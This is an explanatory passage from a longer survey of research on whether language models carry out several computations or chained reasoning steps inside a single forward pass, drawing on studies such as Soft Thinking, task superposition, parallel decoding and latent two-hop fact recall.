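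In the largest test, which used a 10-billion-parameter model, the blended phase made up a quarter of the training steps. The model reached a slightly lower loss than an ordinarily trained one (2.236 against 2.252) in 4,768 GPU-hours instead of 12,311. It also processed about twice as much text, because each step of the blended phase covers 16 times as many tokens.

So a transformer can learn things from averaged tokens that remain useful when it returns to single ones. This doesn't show that it processes the averaged tokens separately. They are neighbours in one text and contribute to one shared prediction, so the model doesn't have to separate them or even recover their order. Peng and colleagues say that a model trained only this way produces nonsense, because its output mixes the probabilities of tokens that belong at different positions. The finished model takes ordinary input, so its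 benchmark scores don't measure how well it handles blended input.

### Soft Thinking

When a language model reasons in writing, it picks one token at each step and receives that token's vector as its next input. Soft Thinking, a method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead gives the model an average of the most likely tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities. The method needs no extra training. The hope was that when two words were both likely, the model could pursue both lines of reasoning at once.

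Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested this on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 64 layers. While the model worked on mathematics problems with Soft Thinking, they stopped at every 50th step and ran two passes. With the preceding context unchanged, one pass received the blend and the other received only the most likely token. The model's internal vectors in the two passes were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996.

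However, these blends were mostly a single token to begin with. Their average entropy, which measures how evenly the weights are spread, was 0.18 nats. An equal blend of two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while 0.18 corresponds to roughly 95% of one token and 5% of another. If the two tokens' vectors are perpendicular and equally long, a 95-to-5 blend has a cosine similarity of 0.9986 with the main token before the model processes it. A similarity of 0.996 is therefore about what one would expect even from a model that preserved the blend.

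The entropy also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.34, so most steps probably had almost no blending and a few had much more. Many of the blends involved punctuation or formatting, and the researchers note that a mixture of two kinds of bracket doesn't represent two lines of reasoning.

They therefore repeated the test with equal weights for the 3, 10 or 15 most likely tokens. They report that in the middle layers, the model's state still came to resemble its state when given only the top token. Equal weights don't indicate which token was most likely, but the preceding text does, and the model may have used it to favour that token. The comparison relies partly on the logit lens, which can miss information in the middle layers.

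With equal blends of three tokens, QwQ-32B still solved 94.0% of the problems in one test set, compared with 97.1% with ordinary reasoning. It used about 25% more tokens than with ordinary reasoning. That run also ended Soft Thinking early when the model was confident, so it is hard to tell how much the blends contributed.

A test on a smaller model, Pythia-1B, gave the blend a better chance of persisting. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues chose tokens at random, averaged them equally, and used the logit lens to measure the entropy of the model's predictions at each layer. The entropy fell sharply in the last few layers, however many tokens they had blended. In a copy of the model with random weights, it stayed near its maximum throughout. Across checkpoints saved during pretraining, the entropy at the final layer declined gradually as the model was trained on more text.

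The researchers conclude that training on next-token prediction teaches models to commit to one token. They found signs of superposition only in small models they had trained from scratch to reason in vectors.

### Does a confident output mean that the other inputs are gone?

The entropy of Pythia's output measures only how widely the model spreads its predictions, so the result doesn't show that the model picks one of the blended tokens and discards the rest. A confident prediction can depend on several inputs. In the neon and spider example, a model that is almost certain of 18 has very low entropy, although it used both facts. Pythia's prediction might also have come from none of the blended tokens, for instance if the model tends to predict a comma after meaningless input.

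High entropy in the earlier layers is no better evidence that the tokens are still there, because the untrained network with random weights had the highest entropy.

The last layer is also a poor place to check whether information was lost, because its output at a position is used only to predict the next token. Later positions use attention to read from earlier layers, so they could still use both tokens if those layers had kept information about both. The collapse matters more in Soft Thinking, because the output probabilities determine the next blend. If almost all the probability falls on one token, the next input contains very little information about the alternatives.

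Finding where the information disappears would require comparing the blend with each of its tokens inside the network. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*. They collected nearly a million steps of Soft Thinking from QwQ-32B on competition mathematics. For each step they analysed, they ran separate passes with the blend, its top token and the runner-up. The model's predictions from the blend were usually almost the same as those from the top token, and often about as different as possible from those from the runner-up. Since one token usually dominates such blends, this alone doesn't show that the model can't use two.

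They then looked at steps where the top token and the runner-up led to very different predictions, and blended the two with weights of 60% and 40%. At each layer, they used the logit lens to list the ten highest-ranked predictions for the blend and the top five for each token alone, so the blend's list had room for both sets of five. In the first two or three layers, the blend's overlap with both sets grew. After that, its overlap with the top token's set rose to 100%, while its overlap with the runner-up's set shrank, though not to zero, because the two sets had some predictions in common.

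This suggests that the runner-up fades well before the output. It is better evidence than the entropy in Pythia because it tracks each token separately. Still, the runner-up could remain in a form that doesn't appear in the lens's top ten. The top token also had two advantages, a larger weight and a better fit with the preceding text. Giving the runner-up 60% of the weight would help show which of these mattered.

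The result is compatible with Superposed Decoding because Wu and colleagues deliberately chose tokens that lead to different continuations, whereas the drafts about the Titanic can mostly share a continuation.

If the model follows only the top token, Soft Thinking should behave much like greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely token), and it did. The top tokens from each step of Soft Thinking formed a text closer to the greedy output than ordinary randomly sampled text was. Across eight benchmarks, Soft Thinking averaged 2 to 6 points below ordinary sampling, depending on which of three models was tested.

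Adding random noise to the weights of each blend raised the averages to between 0.4 and 1.1 points above ordinary sampling. The noise sometimes changes which token has the largest weight, so the model can take a different single path each time. The improvement therefore doesn't require the model to follow several paths at once.

Neither study used a blend whose parts have separate, known answers, such as an equal blend of "neon" and "carbon" in the earlier prompt. Researchers running that test would need to check for the two separate answers, 18 and 14, and also for 16, which would suggest that the model had averaged the two atomic numbers into 8 before adding the spider's legs.

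## Given several questions or tasks in one prompt, can a model do them all at once?

Ordinary language models handle blended inputs badly. A prompt can instead present several tasks one after another as normal text. In some experiments, the prompt doesn't specify which task to do, and the researchers check whether the model's output probabilities cover the correct answers to several of them. In others, the model must output a single number that depends on every answer, like the sum in the neon and spider example.

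### Prompts that mix tasks

In in-context learning, a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. After "11 + 26 → 37" and more lines like it, a model will continue "91 + 83 →" with 174. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) mixes examples of different tasks in the same prompt. One prompt contained sums with answers written as numerals or as words in English, French or Spanish. It had 20 examples of each of these four kinds, in random order, and ended with "91 + 83 →". Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers 52%, 22%, 13% and 11% of the probability, leaving 2% for everything else.

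The researchers ran 100 such prompts for each of four sets of tasks, on GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B. In the second set, the answer in each example was a country's capital, its continent, or its name in capital letters. In the third, the answer was the first of two numbers, the second, or their sum. In the fourth, it was the first or last letter of a word, in upper or lower case. In every set, each model gave a non-negligible median probability to the correct answers for at least two tasks.

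The models' probabilities did not exactly match the mix of examples. Although every task had 20 examples, Llama-3 favored sums in numerals, Qwen favored sums in English words, and GPT-3.5 strongly favored naming the capital. All three gave almost no probability to the answers for the last-letter tasks and a lot to answers that were wrong for every task in that set.

Xiong and colleagues summarize the behaviour with a formula, which they describe as a simplification:

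P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) · P(task | prompt),

where the sum runs over the tasks. Take the earlier prompt that mixes addition and multiplication and ends with 10 and 8. Suppose the model gives addition a weight of 60%, and would give 18 a probability of 0.95 if all the examples were additions. Then 18 should get 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. If the model is right 90% of the time when it multiplies, 80 should get 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

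### Why two correct answers take two computations

All these probabilities come from one vector, the one at the last position of the prompt. To give 57% to 18 and 36% to 80, that vector has to favor both numbers over tens of thousands of other tokens in the vocabulary. The correct sum and product change with every query, so a model that had computed only the sum could not consistently give the product a high probability too. The model must therefore have computed the product even in the runs where it outputs 18.

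The amount of computation depends on the tasks. The sums in four languages all use the same addition, and then the result is written in different ways. Copying a number takes very little computation. Naming a capital and a continent is a better test because it requires two separate facts. Both facts are about the same country, though, so the model doesn't have to keep two inputs apart.

A high probability for an answer longer than one token is weaker evidence about the pass over the prompt than a high probability for a one-token answer, such as a single letter or the name of a continent. That pass produces only the first token of the answer. The French for 174, for example, is "cent soixante-quatorze", and to predict "cent" the model only needs to determine that the sum is between 100 and 199. Later passes produce the rest, with "cent" already in their input.

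Once the model samples a token, the other answers are lost. If the token is "cent", the text now begins an answer in French, and the model continues in French. Xiong and colleagues call this "generation collapse". A program with access to the probabilities could still read several one-token answers from a single pass. For longer answers, the researchers point to a possible remedy in Superposed Decoding, the method that writes several drafts by blending their latest tokens. That method has worked for drafts that can mostly share a continuation, which answers in French and English can't do.

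### How the examples combine

Text on the internet is full of lists that mix things, so a pretrained model may have learned to handle mixed examples directly. To test whether a model needs such training, Xiong and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model with about 86 million parameters from scratch, using prompts that each contained examples of only one task. Each task was to return the character at a particular position in a string of eight different characters. The researchers then gave the model prompts in which some examples returned the second character and others the sixth. When half the examples came from each task, the model gave each answer a probability of about 0.5, and the probabilities changed with the mix. They got similar results with a second model trained to add a fixed number between 0 and 9.

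This differs somewhat from what we would expect of a model that had learned that each prompt in its training data has one task. Such a model would identify the single task that best explains all the examples. Suppose it assigns an example 100 times less probability if the example doesn't fit the task. With 11 examples of one task and 9 of the other, the first task explains two more examples, so the model should favour it by 100 × 100, or 10,000 to 1. A model whose probabilities follow the mix would instead split them about 55 to 45. The trained network's behaviour looks more like averaging over the examples than searching for one task that explains them all.

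Xiong and colleagues also designed a seven-layer transformer that does this averaging explicitly:

1. For every example in the prompt, it runs all K tasks on the example's input, using a separate attention head for each task.
2. It subtracts the example's given answer from each result. A difference close to zero marks the task that the example belongs to.
3. It averages these marks over all the examples, which gives each task's share of the prompt.
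4. It weights each task's answer to the final query by that share.

The design needs K heads in every attention layer to run K tasks, one for each task. Unlike computation in superposition, it doesn't rely on neurons that serve many functions. Like the earlier constructions, it doesn't show what a model would learn in training.

Xiong and colleagues studied task vectors in a pretrained model, Llama-3 8B. A task vector is an internal vector taken from a prompt with examples of a task. Inserting it into a run without examples makes the model do the same task. The task vectors from mixed prompts lay between those from single-task prompts, at positions that matched the mix. With two tasks, they fell roughly on the line connecting the two single-task vectors. However, the researchers projected the vectors onto two axes chosen to separate the tasks, which could hide differences in other directions.

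They then tested whether mixing task vectors has the same effect as mixing examples. They inserted λV₁ + (1 − λ)V₂ into new runs, where V₁ and V₂ are the vectors for two tasks and λ is between 0 and 1. The model again gave probability to both answers, but it gave more to irrelevant outputs than with real mixed prompts, and the split followed λ less closely. When the tasks were translating numbers into German and Italian, irrelevant outputs together took a large share, although the two correct answers usually still ranked first and second. Averaging the task vectors is enough to produce task superposition, but Xiong and colleagues conclude that it isn't the full explanation.

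More recent work shows how a model builds such a vector from individual examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied function vectors, a close relative of task vectors. To obtain one, they add up the outputs, at the last position of the prompt, of the attention heads that carry the task. They also blocked attention so that the last position could see only the query and one example, which gave them a separate vector vᵢ for each example. The vector for the whole prompt was close to a weighted sum,

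v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

The researchers fitted one set of weights to a whole batch of prompts, so each example's weight depends on its place in the list, not its content. The average cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the actual vector was at least 0.925, mainly in tests on Gemma-2-2B with three to ten examples. When they inserted the sum into prompts without examples, it had most of the effect of the actual vector.

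Some of this fit follows from the architecture, because an attention head's output is already a weighted sum over positions. The examples in a prompt also showed the same task, and if their vectors were similar, many weighted sums would fit well. Wang and colleagues report a statistical test that provides evidence against a trivial fit. They did not mix unrelated tasks, but if the vectors also add up when the examples show different tasks, the sum for a prompt with two tasks would contain both in proportion to their weights.

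The weights needn't match the number of examples. In some of the prompts, two thirds of the examples fitted more than one rule, such as changing a character or leaving the word as it is. The attention heads gave more weight to the examples that fitted only one rule, and the difference grew when information could pass between examples in earlier layers. Something similar may explain why the large models favoured some tasks over others when every task had 20 examples, though neither paper tests this.

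Xiong and colleagues also found that larger models do more tasks at once. They gave Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters a two-digit number and examples of six tasks, such as negating it, doubling it and squaring it. They counted how many of the six correct answers were among the model's six most likely outputs. The count mostly rose with model size, and the larger models' probabilities matched the mix of examples better. This measure is generous because an answer can rank sixth with very little probability.

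### Two chains of steps

When a prompt mixes several tasks, a model can do one well and another badly and still get credit for the first. If the output has to combine the answers, they all have to be right for the output to be right.

Two researchers ran tests of this kind on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on each type of problem and told it to reply with only a number. Each problem took several steps in a row, so the researchers could compare how many steps the model managed when given one problem and when given two. For example, if it could do six steps on a single problem and five on each of two given together, it would be doing ten steps in one pass, which would be evidence of parallel work.

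The first type of problem used a function f that rearranges the numbers from 1 to 30, so that f(3) might be 17 and f(17) might be 8. The prompt listed all the values of f and asked for the result of applying it to a number k times. After 900 training examples, the model could apply f up to six times, though its accuracy fell gradually as k increased. At seven, it was no better than guessing.

The researchers then asked the model for the sum f(f(x)) + g(g(y)), where f and g are different functions. The model never learned this, even after they cut the range from 30 numbers to 6 and added easier training examples. The problem is probably not too little serial depth, because the longest chain here is two lookups and an addition, and the model had already done six lookups in a row.

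GPT-3.5 did learn f(x) + g(y), with about 100% accuracy, so it could look up two values and add them in one pass. It had trouble when both lookups had to be repeated. It had some success when only g was applied twice, but none when only f was, and the researchers had no explanation for the difference.

The model may fail because f and g compete for a single circuit, as two questions about animals' legs might. The researchers suggest testing two very different tasks, which might use different parts of the residual stream. A lack of room in one vector is a less natural explanation, because the model could work on f and g at different positions in the prompt.

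The second type of problem was about piles of rocks, with instructions that alternated between adding a few rocks and multiplying the pile. For one pile, the model learned to follow five operations fairly accurately. When asked for the total of two piles, it could handle three operations on one pile and one on the other. With three operations on one and two on the other, its accuracy was low and possibly no better than guessing. That problem takes six operations, counting the final addition, which is one more than the model handled for a single pile. But the numbers were smaller with two piles, so the researchers didn't consider this result much evidence that the model worked on both piles in parallel.

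In the third type, each term of a number sequence depended on the two before it, and the model had to add a term from one sequence to a term from another. In almost every version, 1,000 training examples weren't enough for it to learn even a₃ + b₃, the sum of the first terms it had to compute. The model did poorly on such sequences in general, so this result is weaker evidence about parallel work than the one for f and g.

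In a side test, by contrast, the model learned with enough fine-tuning to add at least about 50 numbers in one pass, with no sign of a limit. The order of the numbers doesn't matter in a plain sum, so a network can collect many of them at once instead of going through them one by one.

Critics questioned whether OpenAI's fine-tuning could have taught the model much. OpenAI had not disclosed how the service worked, but its low price suggested that it trained a small set of added weights without changing the original ones (a technique called LoRA). One critic argued that such light training is good at adding facts but seldom adds new abilities. DataMUX, which did learn to process many inputs at once, was trained much more heavily.

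The researchers replied that they wanted to bring out abilities the model already had, and that the fine-tuning clearly helped. When they instead put 50 worked examples in the prompt, the model failed even at f(x) + g(y). They tried to repeat the tests with full training on open models, but their hardware could barely handle Pythia-1.4B. They call their results preliminary. The failure is reasonable evidence that GPT-3.5 did little parallel work of this kind by default, but it doesn't show what a transformer could learn to do.

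### Adding up separate facts

Newer models do well on questions very similar to the one about neon and the spider. In January 2023, Leo Gao asked on the prediction site Manifold whether, by 2026, a language model would be able to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death without writing any reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) gave this problem to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Both answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

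A model might already know the answer to one famous question, so Greenblatt generated a set of similar ones. In each, the model has to recall and add two numbers, such as the age at which Rosalind Franklin died and the number of crusades to the Holy Land. In a harder version, it has to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum. The models had to answer immediately.

| What the model had to give | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
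|---|---|---|
| Sum of two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Sum of an atomic number and an age at death | 85.1% | 91.5% |
| Name of the element with that number | 7.3% | 36.0% |

The models reached these figures with help from their prompts, which began with worked examples. Opus 4.5's prompt also contained each question five times, and Gemini's had a count to 300 between the question and the answer, which gave both models more positions to compute at. Gemini still got 86.7% of the simple sums right without the count. Opus 4.5 got 64.7% right without the repeats or worked examples.

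Gemini's results are a little less certain because Google doesn't let users turn its reasoning off. Greenblatt started the answer for the model and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. Gemini may still have sometimes reasoned without the service returning the text, but Greenblatt puts the chance that this greatly inflated the results at a bit under 10%.

The simple sums are good evidence that one pass can answer two unrelated questions. The facts come from different fields, and the answers vary so widely that a model that retrieved only one would rarely produce the right total. The model is also unlikely to have memorized the sum, because few texts would mention it.

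Naming the element adds only one more lookup, but accuracy falls from 86% to 7%. If the models could do that lookup as reliably as they recall other single facts, accuracy would have dropped by only a few points. But this lookup can't begin until the sum is ready, and by then the pass may have few layers left. Greenblatt also left atomic numbers out of the facts used in the harder version, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

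Newer models have raised this limit. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, and to reply only with the element that has that atomic number. Astra was right in all 20 attempts, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30% of the time.

### What happens with more facts?

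Greenblatt also tested sums of up to ten facts. The models did better on these than on chains with the same number of steps. Greenblatt recalls guessing that they would get about half of the five-fact sums right, but they got fewer.

Falling accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model is running out of capacity, because each added fact is another chance to make a mistake. As in the baseline for two independent questions, if each lookup succeeds with probability p, N lookups all succeed with probability pᴺ:

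| Accuracy per fact | Two facts | Three facts | Five facts | Ten facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

A model that recalls each fact correctly 95% of the time should therefore get only 77% of five-fact sums right, even with unlimited capacity to work in parallel. Accuracy has to fall faster than this to show interference.

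The models seem to have made more mistakes on the sums than errors in recalling single facts would explain. Gemini got 89.0% of the two-fact sums right, which works out to about 94% per fact if all its mistakes came from recall. At that rate it should get about 75% of the five-fact sums right, but the models got less than 50%. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the individual questions in Greenblatt's multi-step dataset correctly, and many of the facts in the sums are of the same kinds. Two such lookups should both succeed more than 99% of the time, but Opus 4.5 got only 85.7% of the two-fact sums right.

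Those extra mistakes could come from the addition instead of the lookups. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, 2025) found that language models add two numbers reasonably well but do much worse with more than two. Models write a sum from left to right, so they have to produce its first digit before working through the rest. The models in the study appeared to look only one digit ahead to decide whether to carry a 1. For 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, which suggests no carry, so a model that follows this rule starts its answer with 3. But the last digits add up to 12, which carries a 1 into the middle column and makes it 10, so the answer is 402. Such chains of carries are more common when adding more numbers.

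It is unclear whether this applies to Greenblatt's tests, since Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro may add differently. A simple control would be to give the models the same sums with the facts replaced by numbers. If accuracy fell just as fast, the lookups would not be the cause. GPT-3.5's success with 50 numbers shows that a fine-tuned model can do long sums in one pass, but the newer models had no such training.

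With six facts, Gemini's answer was within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, although the median total was 288. Many of the facts were ages at death, and leaving one out would usually make the answer wrong by far more than 10. So in most cases Gemini must have had at least a rough value for all the larger numbers. Some of these values may have been inexact, since guessing 65 for someone who died at 70 would still give a close total. Its answers also tended to be too low, especially with three and four facts, and Greenblatt suggests that it may sometimes skip a number.

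The model can recall each fact at its own place in the prompt, so a single vector doesn't have to hold all six lookups at once.

### Giving each question its own output

Asking for the sum of two answers is an awkward way to get both from one pass, since one can't recover 10 and 8 from 18. But the pass computes a vector at every position of the prompt, and software can take a next token from more than one of these vectors. Several systems use this to answer many questions about one document.

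Batch prompting, the obvious alternative, lists all the questions in one prompt and has the model write the answers one after another. This takes a separate pass for every token of every answer. Earlier answers can also affect later ones, because the model reads everything it has written so far. *Read Once, Answer Many* (Zhao and Flanigan, 2026) tested batch prompting on two reading-comprehension datasets and found that it can lower the quality of the answers.

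*Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (Glavas, Vedula and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems. The prompt contains the document followed by all the questions. One pass over it gives the first token of every answer, each from the end of its question. The program appends these tokens to the prompt, and the next pass gives the second token of every answer.

The program keeps the questions apart by changing what each position can attend to. A model normally turns attention scores into weights with a softmax, which makes each weight proportional to e^score. The program adds −∞ to the score of any token that belongs to another question, so that token's weight is exactly zero. It also numbers the positions as if each question came directly after the document. Each question then goes through the same computation as it would in its own prompt, and gets the same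 answer. The method works with existing models without fine-tuning.

Glavas and colleagues report up to seven times the throughput of standard decoding. The gain comes from loading data from memory less often. To write a token, a model has to load the stored results for the whole document, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. If 50 questions share a pass, the model can load those results once for all of them. The arithmetic per token increases slightly because the model also computes scores that the program then discards.

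Zhao and Flanigan's system, Parallel Prompting, works in much the same way. With 64 to 256 questions about documents of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, it ran CodeLlama-7B 3.7 times as fast as a widely used serving program on one type of graphics processor, and about six times as fast on another. On models with a more compact form of attention, which load less for each token, it was only 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast. Putting as many questions as possible into one request doesn't give the highest speed, because each question's attention step must also skip over the tokens of all the others.

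These systems answer hundreds of questions per pass, in the sense that one run through the layers produces a token for each. But they don't show how much a single vector can do, because each question has its own vectors and the mask keeps them from mixing with those of other questions. If one question were about neon's atomic number and another about the number of legs on a spider, the answers would be 10 and 8, but no position would have access to both numbers to add them.

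In *Multi-Stream LLMs*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the parallel texts influence each other. They fine-tune a model to read and write several streams of tokens, such as one for the user's words, one for the model's reply and one for its thinking. Each pass produces the next token in every output stream. Each token's probability depends on all earlier tokens in all streams, but not on the tokens other streams produce in the same pass. So one stream could work out 10 while another works out 8, and a later pass could add them.

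In one illustration, a user describes mixing bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner. While the message is still coming in, the model identifies the resulting toxic gas in its thinking stream and, in its reply stream, tells the user to stop and leave. An ordinary chat model would have to wait for the end of the message, then think, then reply.

Little existing text has this form, so Su and colleagues had other language models write it. In one method, they asked for a table with a column for each stream and a row for each time step, written row by row so that no stream could use words from later steps. When they rewrote existing text instead, they had another model check each sample and discarded any in which a reply relied on something the user hadn't yet written. They also gave each stream its own position numbers and added a learned vector to its tokens to identify the stream. They report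 that the resulting models respond much sooner and mostly keep their performance on standard tasks.

Even here, each stream has its own vector at every step. Moshi, a 2024 speech model that Su and colleagues describe as close in spirit to their own design, instead adds the vectors of the user's speech, its own speech and some accompanying context into one input per time step. It is therefore a working system that runs on superposed inputs. But its streams all belong to one conversation, so processing them together is a different task from answering two unrelated questions.

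## When a question takes several steps, are they done inside the pass?

Adding two facts takes little serial depth, because a model can look up both at once. Other questions require the lookups to happen in order. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find that John Lennon performed the song before it can look up his wife. Researchers call each lookup a hop, and they call Lennon, the unstated result that links the two hops, the bridge entity.

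A model that immediately answers "Yoko Ono" may have done both hops within one pass, or it may have skipped the first, since many texts about the song mention her. To tell which happened, researchers either examine the model's computation during the pass or write questions that don't allow this shortcut.

### Two hops, layer by layer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced questions like this one through six open models from the Llama and Pythia families. They used Patchscopes, a method that turns an internal vector into text. They took the vector at "Imagine" from some layer and inserted it into a second prompt, at the end of a list of names with short descriptions. If the vector represents John Lennon, the model then names and describes him. This often works in early layers, where the logit lens finds nothing.

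In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, a correctly answered question typically goes through three stages:

1. At around layer 9, the vector at "Imagine" begins to represent John Lennon.
2. At around layer 10, attention starts to move this information to the last word, "is".
3. At around layer 13 or 14, the vector at "is" begins to represent Yoko Ono.

These are averages. With Patchscopes, the researchers found the bridge entity at "Imagine" in only 46% of the questions this model answered correctly. Patchscopes may have missed some cases, or the model may have reached some answers another way. The researchers also blocked "is" from attending to "Imagine", seven layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. With this test and two ways of decoding the vector at "is", they detected information moving between the two positions in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, depending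 on the model.

The two hops tend to happen at different positions as well as in different layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar pattern. In that study's model, the vector at the word for the second relation (such as "spouse") begins to favour the final answer after layer 5.

Decoding a bridge entity doesn't prove that the model uses it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one to complete the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They trained a more readable stand-in for the model, with 30 million features in place of its MLP neurons, and used it to graph which features activate which. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activate features that make the model name a capital. Together,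 the two branches lead to "Austin".

The researchers then checked the graph by changing features in the actual model. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened but the features for naming a capital barely changed. When they suppressed "capital", the reverse happened. So this two-hop question also involves some parallel work, because the model can find the state independently of working out what kind of answer to give.

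In the most informative test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and identified the features that represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin couldn't have produced this answer, so later layers must have used the state to find its capital. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state also made the model name that place's capital, but sometimes required a stronger change.

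The graph also contained a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes. The Dallas prompt therefore shows that a production model can do two steps in one pass, but not how often it does.

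*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a related result for models that take images as well as text. Replacing a model's internal concept of what the input showed could redirect its answer to a question several steps away. The replacement excluded words for the final answer, so it didn't simply insert the new answer.

### When the first hop finishes too late

Models often answer questions about two facts correctly but fail a question that combines them. Biran and colleagues suggest that this happens when the first fact is retrieved too late in the pass. A model can store a fact in particular layers, and a pass goes through each layer only once. To name the spouse of the singer of "Imagine", for example, a model has to identify John Lennon and then look up his spouse. If the vector begins to represent Lennon only after the layers that store his marriage, the second lookup can't happen.

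In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later on average when the model failed. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared at around layer 12 instead of layer 9. In the other two models it appeared slightly earlier, so lateness can't be the only cause of the failures.

Researchers tested the idea with a method called back-patching. They recorded the vector at one position in a late layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the pass continue, so that the vector went through some of the layers a second time. For 32% to 66% of the questions the model had first answered wrong, depending on the model and the position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

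This fits the explanation, but the figures come from a lenient test. A question counted as fixed if any pair of a later and an earlier layer worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. Some of the successes may be luck, and the researchers had no way to tell in advance which pair would work.

Pan and colleagues describe a different failure, in which the bridge entity remains so strong in late layers that it outweighs the final answer. When they changed the architecture so that lower layers could reuse results from higher ones, two-hop accuracy rose substantially. This also suggests that the order of the layers is part of the problem.

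### Questions without shortcuts

Models can answer some two-hop questions correctly without combining the two facts, so their accuracy can greatly overstate how well they combine facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to find the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But it could skip the year, because Johansson's name often appears near "United States". It could also ignore her name and guess the United States because it is such a common answer.

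They designed a set of questions to block both shortcuts. To block the first, they searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training data and dropped every question whose first entity and answer appeared together in any document, under any of their known names. They used public data as a substitute because companies rarely publish their own training data. They also checked the remaining questions with Google searches, and results on some types of question remained strong.

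To catch guessing, they asked each model the same question with the key information removed, as in "the year the person was born". If the model still gave the right answer, they didn't count that question for that model. They also left out universities and people whose names give away their country. A model's score is the share of questions it answered correctly, counting only those where it knew each of the two facts on its own.

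| Bridge entity | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are low mainly because 96% of the questions have a year as their intermediate answer. Screening removed most of the others because people and facts about their countries often appear together. GPT-4o scored 92.8% overall when it could write out its reasoning, so the difficulty was in combining the facts within the pass.

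It isn't clear why countries work so much better than years as bridge entities. Yang and colleagues speculate that facts about countries appear together, or already combined, more often in training data. Using Patchscopes, they found that Mistral 7B represented the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year. So the first hop may fail in many of the year questions.

On a comparison set with nearly the same mix of question types but no screening, average scores were about three times as high.

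Yang and colleagues also studied OLMo 7B, whose training texts are public and available in their original order, so they could be sure that the first entity and the answer never appeared together in those texts. In 110 cases, the model learned both separate facts at some point in training. It answered the combined question correctly at some point in only 13 of these, and in 12 of the 13 it had learned the separate facts first. Even a small model can evidently combine facts it learned separately, but it rarely does.

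### Invented facts

Another way to rule out memorization is to teach a model invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses 693 made-up married couples. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts, with 30 phrasings of each question and answer. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included the two-hop question of where the first person's spouse was born, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. The researchers then asked the same question about the other 243 couples.

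The models had learned the separate facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could reason in writing, but all four performed at chance when they had to answer immediately.

The researchers then varied how the models got the facts. They ran these further tests on Llama 3 8B:

| Source of the two facts | Two-hop accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Both from fine-tuning, in separate documents | Chance |
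| Both from fine-tuning, in the same document | Above chance |
| Both in the prompt, among facts about ten other couples | Above chance |
| First from fine-tuning, second from original training | About 20% |

The same-document result is weak evidence of two hops. Balesni and colleagues point out that when Russ, Hay and Showing appear in the same training document, a model can learn to predict Showing directly from Russ.

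The last row is much stronger evidence. The researchers taught the model, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. No text could have linked the fictional person to Scala's real creator, Martin Odersky. Across 17 such sets of invented facts, the model correctly recalled over 99% of the first facts (such as the person's favourite language) and about 65% of the second (such as the language's creator). If it had combined them perfectly, its accuracy would have been about 65%, but its actual accuracy was a little under a third of that.

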